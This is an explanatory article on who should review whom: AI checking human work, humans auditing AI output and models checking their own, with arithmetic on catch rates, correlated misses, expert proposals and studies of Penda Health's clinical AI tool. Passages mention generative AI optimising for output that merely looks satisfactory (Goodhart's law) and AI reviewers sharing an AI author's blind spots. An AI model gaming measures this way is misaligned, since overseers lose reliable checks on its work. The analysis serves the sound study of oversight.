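# Who Should Review Whom: AI Checking Human Work, Humans Checking AI Output, and AI Checking Itself

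## Authors, reviewers and the arithmetic of catching errors

Review means examining a piece of work before other people rely on it. Journals send manuscripts to referees, hospital pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and software companies ask one programmer to read another's code changes before they go into the product. Each arrangement has an author, who produces the work or proposes an action, and a reviewer, who checks it and can flag, correct or block it.

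Until recently, authors and reviewers were both people, but either can now be an AI system. A language model is an AI system trained to produce text or code, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, for example by running commands or sending email.

### The pairings

An AI system reviews human work when a job applicant pastes a cover letter into ChatGPT and asks what is wrong with it. Such requests are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about two-thirds of writing requests at work involve existing text, although that includes requests for summaries as well as edits and criticism.

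A person reviews an AI system's work when an office manager has a model draft the reply to a complaint and reads it before sending it. A model reviews its own work when a student asks a chatbot to solve a physics problem and then to check its answer. One model reviews another's work when a software team has Claude write a change to a program and GPT check it for bugs.

The last two pairings can be hard to tell apart from the outside. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, that writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The model is therefore checking its own work, though a programmer may experience the writer and reviewer as two tools.

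### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates bad work from good. The catch rate is the share of errors the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. Suppose 50 items in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
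| Wrong items | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound items | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All items | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, about 30%. The reviewer judges most items correctly, but sound items outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so the small rate of false alarms among them accounts for most of the flags. A more careful author would lower the share of correct flags further. If only 10 items in the batch were wrong, the same reviewer would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

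Whether 30% is good enough depends on how much loss a correct flag prevents and how much work flags create. Trębacz and colleagues calculate a flag's value as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of having a person check it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a flag and a false one wastes another five. A flag with a 30% chance of being right is then worthwhile only if catching the error saves more than 45 minutes of later trouble. Catching a bug in a payment system easily saves that much, but catching a typo in a comment does not. OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate for its reviewer to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool.

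Checking a reviewer's flags shows what share of them are right. The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the errors that everybody missed. One solution is to plant errors. For *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (OpenAI, 2024), people inserted bugs into code and then read a model's critiques to see whether it had found them.

Another method is to use old errors that have since come to light. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,800 past software changes in which people had later confirmed a bug. They gave each change to a reviewing agent without mentioning that a bug existed, and counted a catch if one of the agent's five top-ranked comments matched the bug. On the 1,000 changes from open-source projects, the best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs. The best result from a model five months older was 47.7%.

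Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, ran a similar test on 174 changes, and their best agents found only about a third of the known defects. The two results are compatible because Pereira and colleagues tested older and smaller models, and used only defects that any original review had missed. Yang and colleagues' best agent also did worse on bugs of that sort, catching 64.2% of them, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted in time. Catch rates depend on both the reviewer and the set of errors, so they are hard to interpret without a description of the set.

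A team can't infer what share of defects a reviewer catches from how sensible its comments look. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful in some way, but the tool caught 8.1% of the known defects.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer may catch some of the 10 errors that slipped through. Suppose this reviewer also misses 20% of errors. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a fifth of the remaining 10, and 2 errors survive. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, all 10 survive. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) work through the same case in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if their errors fully coincide.

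Most real pairs fall in between. Where both reviewers have the same miss rate, the chance that both miss a given error is

**m² + r·m(1 − m)**

Here m is the miss rate (one minus the catch rate) and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is r times m(1 − m), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version, in which the two miss rates can differ.

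With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so 6 of the 50 errors remain. The second reviewer has removed 4 errors, whereas an independent one would have removed 8. This reviewer misses 20% of all errors but 60% of those the first reviewer missed, which are the only ones left to catch. At r = 0.25, roughly the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models judging the same false claims, 4 errors would remain.

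When two reviewers have different miss rates, the chance that both miss an error cannot exceed the lower of the two rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of reviewers with miss rates of 10% and 5%. The pair misses 0.5% of errors if the misses are independent and 5% if they overlap completely. Testing each reviewer separately would not show where in that tenfold range the pair falls.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If a flag from either reviewer counts, and their false alarms are independent, the number of sound items flagged rises from 95 to about 180. With r = 0.5 on the misses, the second reviewer adds 4 correct flags and about 85 wrong ones.

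When reviewers miss the same errors, estimates of the total can also come out too low. The mathematician George Pólya proposed estimating how many errors a text contains by multiplying the numbers found by each of two proofreaders and dividing by the number both found. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that this estimate is usually close when the proofreaders work independently. In the running example, independent reviewers would each find 40 errors and have 32 in common, and 40 × 40 ÷ 32 gives the true total of 50. With r = 0.5, they would have 36 in common, and the estimate would drop to about 44. Since the two would have found 44 different errors between them, anyone relying on the estimate would conclude that none were left, when 6 remained.

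### The author counts too

The same arithmetic applies to an author and a single reviewer. An error survives when the author makes it and the reviewer misses it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the probability of this as the product of the author's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate, plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss mistakes in the same places the author tends to make them.

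Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem argues that an author and a reviewer built on the same model, or on much the same training data, have a further reason to fail together, since a model that treats a mistake as normal when writing will probably do the same when reviewing.

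His proposed test compares how often a reviewer misses a particular author's errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If a reviewer overlooks 20% of planted errors but 40% of the author's own, then 20 of the 50 errors in the example survive, rather than the 10 expected from its catch rate on planted errors. Independence therefore depends on both the author and the reviewer, so the same reviewer can be a good check on one author and a poor check on another.

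The extreme case, r = 1, does occur. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a data pipeline for a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of constants. Both used that table to interpret a satellite's status code, so their results could never differ on what a code meant. Someone found the errors only after taking a second look, because the results "felt thin", and going back to the page where the catalogue defines its codes.

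### When checking is easier than producing

Review is worthwhile if checking a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. For some tasks, it takes far less. Wei's first example in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* is sudoku. Solving a puzzle involves trying digits and backtracking from contradictions, while checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once.

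*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check could in principle produce a solution by generating candidates and testing them one by one. Producing a solution is therefore harder than checking one because there are many candidates to test. Whether some clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, a famous open problem in mathematics.

Proofs are the clearest example of work that is easier to check than to produce. Finding a proof may take years, but once it is written formally, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules of logic. This takes minutes or hours and requires no insight. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checks that are sound and take little effort exist only in formal settings, and it lists proof checkers, running programs and the rules of games. Even a proof checker tests only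 whether the proof establishes the statement as written, so if the author formalised the wrong statement, a valid proof of it still passes.

Outside formal settings the advantage shrinks, though it does not always vanish. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models solved difficult mathematics problems in ordinary prose and then judged each step of their own solutions, and human experts supplied the correct verdicts. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. If they had simply approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, because they would have agreed with the experts on exactly the steps that were right. The models therefore caught more errors than they raised false alarms, but they may still have missed many errors.

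The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking factual answers than at producing them. Answering a factual question involves little search, and a model that does not know when a treaty was signed will have trouble judging a proposed date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier tests in which one model was no better at checking answers than at giving them on a standard set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts did find an advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

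Checking can even be harder than writing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that when many answers are acceptable, an author needs to produce only one and can avoid borderline cases, while a reviewer has to judge whatever is submitted. For example, writing a plainly fair contract clause is easier than deciding whether someone else's doubtful clause is fair enough.

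A long report with many sources is much harder to check than a completed sudoku. To check it properly, a reviewer must open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. At five minutes a citation, a report with 120 citations takes ten hours to check, which may be longer than a model needed to write it. Even then, the reviewer won't have looked for sources the author should have cited but did not. A reviewer who reads only the report can judge whether it is plausible and consistent, but will miss fluent mistakes that pass both tests.

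Even here, though, confirming a specific reported error takes little work. If a reviewer reports that the figure on page 14 does not appear in the cited source, anyone can check this in a few minutes. Approving the document takes much more work, because it amounts to claiming that no such error exists anywhere in it.

### What decides whether a review works

Three quantities matter more than whether the reviewer is a person or a machine. One is how much of the relevant material the reviewer can see. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that could read a program's whole codebase and run it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than the same model shown only the proposed change. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents' catch rates fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there could not be recognised from the change alone.

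Catching errors also depends on how much the reviewer's misses differ from the author's. The covariance in Ghanem's formula measures this, and nobody can work it out from the reviewer's accuracy alone.

The last factor is whether anyone acts on the flags. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. Some of the comments they ignored will have been false alarms, but dismissing a correct flag leaves the error in place. If the reviewer in the example catches 40 of the 50 errors and the author fixes three-quarters of those, 20 errors remain, twice as many as the 10 the reviewer missed.

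## Proposals for who should review whom

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao argued on the social network Mathstodon that AI may be more useful as a critic than as an author. He borrowed terms from computer security, where a "blue team" builds a secure system and a "red team" looks for holes in it. Many proposed uses of AI, such as writing code, put it on the blue team. Tao thought that because AI tools are unreliable and opaque, they might do better on the red team, criticising what human experts had built without replacing it.

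Other writers propose that people audit what AI produces, that AI both produce and audit the work, or that researchers test people and AI as a team. Some would rather keep AI out of the work.

### Tao's case for AI as the critic

In the opening lines, which the grugq (2025) reprinted in a newsletter, Tao calls the blue and red teams "dual", meaning that they mirror each other. But contributions to the two teams combine differently. qsort quotes the central passages in *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*. A blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest part, so a system with one strong part and one weak part is insecure. A red team's findings often add up, so a report listing a serious hole and a trivial one is more useful than a report listing only the serious one. An unreliable contributor may therefore be more useful on the red team.

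Tao added that a blue team can still use unreliable builders if the red team catches almost all of their errors, and that unreliable critics help only if they supplement reliable ones rather than replace them.

The condition on builders is demanding, as the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 errors shows. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 10. If a less reliable author gets 200 items wrong, the same reviewer leaves 40, and would have to catch 95% to leave only 10. An unreliable critic does no comparable damage as long as a competent person checks each flag before acting on it. The errors it misses were already in the work, and its false alarms take time to check.

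The time needed to remove each error is the time it takes to check a flag divided by the share of flags that are right. In the example, checking 135 flags at five minutes each takes about 11 hours and removes 40 errors, or about 17 minutes per error. A person who read all 1,000 items at the same pace would need 83 hours, or about two hours per error if they also found 40. The critic's advantage shrinks quickly when the assumptions change.

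| Case | Flags | Hours of checking | Errors removed | Minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 135 | 11 | 40 | 17 |
| Critic catches only 20% of errors | 105 | 9 | 10 | 53 |
| Careful author, 10 wrong items | 107 | 9 | 8 | 67 |
| Each flag takes 30 minutes to check | 135 | 68 | 40 | 101 |

Even the last row may be a bargain for drug orders and a waste for internal memos.

All these figures assume that people always recognise a false alarm. If they instead act on a tenth of the 95 false alarms, and each time add an error to a correct item, they introduce nine or ten new errors and lose about a quarter of the gain. If they act on more than 42%, the batch ends up with more errors than it had at the start.

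People also need to be free to ignore the critic. When comments are only advice, a team can stop reading them once they aren't worth the effort. If company rules block a change until its author has answered every comment, the team has to spend the 11 hours even if the comments reveal few errors.

The figures also assume that people stay as careful as before. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of 50 errors, leaving 10. Adding a weak critic that catches 40%, with independent misses, reduces the surviving errors to 6. But if the reviewer relaxes because of the critic and catches only 60%, 12 errors survive, which is more than without the critic. The break-even point is a human catch rate of two-thirds. Tao's warning about replacement applies here in a milder form, since a reviewer who relaxes has handed over part of the job.

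### Weak links and bad tests

Programmers who discussed Tao's post pointed out that the weakest-link premise does not always hold, even in security. A burglar can avoid a locked front door by climbing through an open window. But if one door is behind another, the burglar has to get through both, so a flimsy second door does no harm.

Some building work can tolerate errors and some cannot. One false step ruins a proof, but one bad idea in a brainstorming session does not ruin the good ones. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Given a reliable way to pick out a correct solution, the failed attempts do little harm. The harm a bad contribution does depends on how easily someone can recognise and discard it, whether it comes from a builder or a critic.

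A critic's mistakes can also be hard to discard, and the usual example is software tests, which are small programs that run part of a product and check the result. Some programmers let models add tests freely because anyone can delete a bad one. Others, who have maintained old systems, strongly disagree. When an old test fails, the team may not know whether it protects behaviour that customers rely on or merely records how the code worked when someone wrote the test. A false review comment takes five minutes to deal with once, but a bad test that fails after each of twenty later changes takes five minutes each time. A programmer who changes correct code to make a bad test pass also introduces a bug.

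### What remains now that AI can build

AI is a far better builder than it was when Tao wrote his post. Models now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories. In mathematics, *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes a number theory project in which Tao hands out formalisation tasks, which involve rewriting a proof in a language that the proof checker Lean can test. By June 2026, AI was completing almost all of these tasks within hours. Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had taken weeks to claim and finish similar tasks.

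AI systems can also find proofs of their own. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a trial in which the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten problems, expert referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision.

These results contradict a flat rule that AI should criticise and people should build, but they are compatible with the version that Klowden and Tao (2026) had published in March in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Klowden and Tao consider it unsafe to trust AI to build anything beyond what the red team can verify, and they allow that team to include proof checkers. How much AI may build then depends on how good the checking is. Checking is very good for formal proofs, but passing a set of tests establishes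 much less about a program. The fact that AI writes most of a laboratory's code therefore does not show that the laboratory can check it.

Klowden and Tao accept that this reasoning becomes obsolete if AI comes to match experts in every practical respect. Tao has another argument that would hold for longer. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a column for the newspaper *De Tijd*, reports that he advises people to be the blue team themselves and use AI as the critic, because anyone who lets AI build must still be able to evaluate and refine the whole result, and people who stop building gradually lose that ability. A more reliable model would not weaken this argument, and may strengthen it by making delegation more tempting.

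### People as auditors

In the opposite division of labour, AI produces the work and people audit it, on the grounds that people decide what the work is for and answer for it. Mathematicians expressed this view in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not be assigned to automated systems. It also asks referees who use AI to take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

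Tao supplies much of the reasoning behind these proposals. His 2026 essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians would still want from a solved problem. They would want a proof that is correct, that they can understand, that the field accepts as worth having, and that eventually enters the textbooks. AI can speed up finding and checking proofs, but acceptance is a judgement by other mathematicians, and Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot produce it by themselves.

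Tao also cites Goodhart's law as a reason to distrust automated judges of quality. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He thinks generative AI is unusually likely to cause this problem because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory. An automated referee would then be one more measure for authors to satisfy. He would let journals use AI to filter out submissions with missing attributions or incoherent explanations, but he does not believe journals can do without human referees.

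He thinks nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even after a proof checker has accepted it. His standard makes sense when the purpose of the work is understanding, but an engineer who relies on a theorem mostly needs it to be true, and an unexplained proof can still establish that. The case for human auditors is therefore stronger for questions of value and responsibility, including legal responsibility, than for questions of correctness.

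However, there may not be enough auditors. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao writes that many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so. Polished writing also makes auditing harder. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. An AI-polished proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

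Tao would give more prestige to refereeing and explanation, and less to solving a problem first. That might attract more auditors, but it would not make each auditor read faster.

### AI on both sides

The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks human reviewers cannot solve the shortage of auditors. He argues that review works only when author and reviewer work at similar speeds. A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, which a colleague can keep up with, but a model produces that much in seconds. A careful reader needs a few hours to assess one research paper, and AI can draft fifty in that time.

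Monperrus expects overloaded reviewers to burn out, cut corners and eventually approve everything unread, so that an organisation would only appear to review its work. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He concludes that the only stable arrangement for software is to have AI both write and review it, and he wants automated verification for automated papers as well.

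The running example supports his point about volume. An AI critic cuts what the human reviewer must check from 1,000 items to 135 flags, about a seventh. If AI then helps authors produce seven times as much, the reviewer has 945 flags to check, almost the original workload. Tao's arrangement delays the overload, but at high enough volumes people can no longer check every flag either.

However, speed doesn't help an AI reviewer catch errors that it and the AI author both tend to miss. Suppose the reviewer overlooks 40% of the errors made by an author built on a similar model. In a batch ten times the size of the example, with 500 errors, it would miss 200, and no person would be looking for them. Monperrus explains why human review fails when there is too much to review, but he offers no comparable argument that AI review catches enough errors.

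He also treats the volume as fixed. A journal can limit submissions, and a company can merge only as much code as its staff can read, or have them audit a random sample. These arrangements can also be stable, but they reduce output or leave less certainty about each item.

Tao has proposed something in between. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares AI-assisted proofs to cars on roads built for people and horses, and would rather build new roads. For mathematics, this could mean large challenges in which proof checkers verify the solutions, and libraries of rough machine-made proofs for people to refine. Machines would then check machines, much as Monperrus wants, but a proof checker would not share a language model's blind spots.

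### Testing people and AI together

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should measure how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Most benchmarks compare a model working alone with a person working alone. In the paper's view, this steers developers towards replacing people, which harms wages, skills and human control.

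In review, that question can change which tool looks better, because a critic with a lower catch rate can produce a better team. Suppose a person has five hours, enough to check 60 flags. The critic in the running example catches 80% of errors, and a rival catches only 70% but raises false alarms on just 2% of sound items. The rival flags 54 items, so the person can check them all and find the 35 that are real errors. The first critic flags 135 items, so the person can check only 60 of them and, if they come in random order, finds about 18 errors.

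Kulveit and colleagues cite supporting research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict what a highly complex model will do.

They also cite an experiment by Chen and Chan that bears on Tao's advice. In creative work, non-experts who used a language model as a "sounding board", asking for feedback on what they had written, produced work closer in quality to that of experts. When the model acted as a "ghostwriter" and produced the main text, experts did worse because its draft anchored their thinking. This is a separate reason to prefer AI as the critic, since a weak link does not usually ruin creative work. It applies even when the model's draft contains no errors.

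Kulveit and colleagues would choose what to measure based on how AI and people divide the work. When AI recommends and a person decides, they would measure how well people override bad recommendations. When AI decides and a person supervises, they would track how many errors the person detects and whether the person stays attentive.

For a first experiment, they suggest giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI working at different times. The researchers would record speed, quality, and whether people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session, which could show whether working with it improved or eroded their skills, at least in the short run.

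Such experiments are slow and expensive, and their results vary with who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore keep solo benchmarks for basic screening, use simulated people for rapid design work, and reserve real participants mainly for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias. That is a serious gap for research on review, because tired or trusting reviewers are a large part of the problem.

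Their proposal is a way to find out who should review whom, and the results could contradict their position. If AI alone beat every team on some task, the case for keeping people involved would have to be based on wages, skills and control.

### Doing without AI

In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, Jeremy Grifski, a senior lecturer and programmer, rejects both human inspection and a second model as ways to check AI output. Some people are reassured that checks caught lawyers who submitted court filings with invented cases. Grifski replies that these stories include only the errors somebody caught, and asks how many slipped through.

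He doubts that reviewers are thorough, citing his own habits. When he reviews a colleague's code, he skims it and trusts the tests because he trusts the person who wrote it. He cannot extend that trust to a chatbot. He also thinks that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a profession that only reviewed would eventually run out of competent reviewers. He thinks adding another model would not solve the problem, because that model has no sound basis for distinguishing good code from bad.

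Grifski wants people to keep doing the work themselves. He sees no place for generative AI in his own job, and would rather reviewers were paid properly than have their work automated. He answers the claim that AI is here to stay by saying that nobody accepted this about asbestos or CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The comparison shows that societies can give up a harmful technology, but not that AI is harmful enough to justify giving it up. Human authors also make errors that nobody catches, and researchers can plant errors to estimate how many go uncaught. A second model is also more useful than he suggests, since the best agent in Yang and colleagues' tests caught most of the known bugs in open-source code.

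His point about training is harder to answer. Today's expert reviewers mostly learned the work by doing it, so the share of errors they catch is weak evidence of how well people would review work they had never learned to do.

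## AI checking clinicians' decisions

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI as a reviewer, much as Tao recommends. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no doctor to consult. During the visit, a language model checks the officer's notes and flags possible mistakes, and the officer decides what to do about each one. Two large studies have measured the effect, the first mainly on clinicians' errors and the second on patients' health.

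### From the notes to a coloured signal

Penda calls the tool AI Consult. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that runs automatically. The electronic record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medications. Each time a clinician fills in one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifying details.

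Penda's standing instructions to the model describe the clinics, summarise local treatment guidelines and give sample cases for each colour. The model returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

| Signal | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that opens the advice | Nothing |
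| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up with the advice | Acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician is free to change the record, which the model then checks again, or carry on as before.

Penda wrote separate rules for each field. A note should turn red if it reports "no fever" beside a temperature of 40°C, or severe chest pain with no heart or lung tests. The rules are sometimes inconsistent, as when those for vital signs list a breathing complaint with no recorded respiratory rate under yellow in one place and red in another. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda loosened that rule to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

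The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first ran the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to them and found it awkward to change.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a child of two and a half who had been vomiting. The diagnosis left out anaemia, which a blood test had shown. A red alert flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis as doubtful, although a test for strep, the most common bacterial cause, was negative.

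Yellow alerts can also catch serious conditions. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert suggesting that she check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time. The rest is seldom wrong, but it still takes time to read.

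### Fewer errors in the records

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently so that researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the groups in their tables add up to 39,579. The difference is probably due to two swapped digits, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for the AI group and the tables list 20,589.

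OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to count errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| | Relative fall in errors with AI | Visits per error avoided |
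|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Errors were common in both groups. Based on these figures, an estimated 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 57% without the tool and 50% with it.

Two physicians who scored the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians did not know which group a visit belonged to, so random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create one.

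A more serious weakness is that the physicians saw only the records. A clinician who asked about a symptom without writing down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping. Treatment errors fell by 19% to 22% when language models scored the visits, a larger drop than when physicians scored them. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because a model had already been assessing the notes as clinicians wrote them.

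The physicians' scores also provide a rough check on the signals. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, meaning that the model had passed the treatment. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour appeared last, so the colour did not help identify errors.

At first, the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, counting the silent alerts in the group without the tool. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked among their peers. That share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The tool's reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could easily have been chance, to 13%. Because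 Penda improved the software and the coaching at around the same time, the study cannot separate their effects.

The median visit also took longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. AI Consult prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits, so preventing each one took about 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time, although the tool also prevented other kinds of error in those visits.

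It was unclear whether patients benefited. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' later behaviour can also be misleading. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

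### The randomised trial

A second study made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from an alert would still know it when treating the next patient. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

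The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduces failures.

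Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, but a likely reason is that the share of patients in the AI group varied between clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. At Zimmerman, 1,088 saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group would look worse in the raw totals even if the tool helped. Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can happen.

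| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 5,000 (1.7%) | 92 of 5,000 (1.8%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful in the combined totals because most of its patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

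The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it is still uncertain. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

The trial was also small for an outcome this rare. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A 23% reduction from 94 failures would be about 22 fewer, and chance could easily produce a difference of 16 between groups of this size. By a rough calculation, a trial this size would detect a true 23% reduction only about 30% of the time, and would need about four times as many patients to detect it reliably. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting only 14 patients with AI and 17 without it, and detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one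 of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The comparison may also have understated the effect, because officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Some in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began.

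### Why a correct flag may not help the patient

The records improved in the trial, as they had in 2025. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with AI the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in most of the decisions they examined, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small. For example, only 59 patients across the two groups received malaria drugs.

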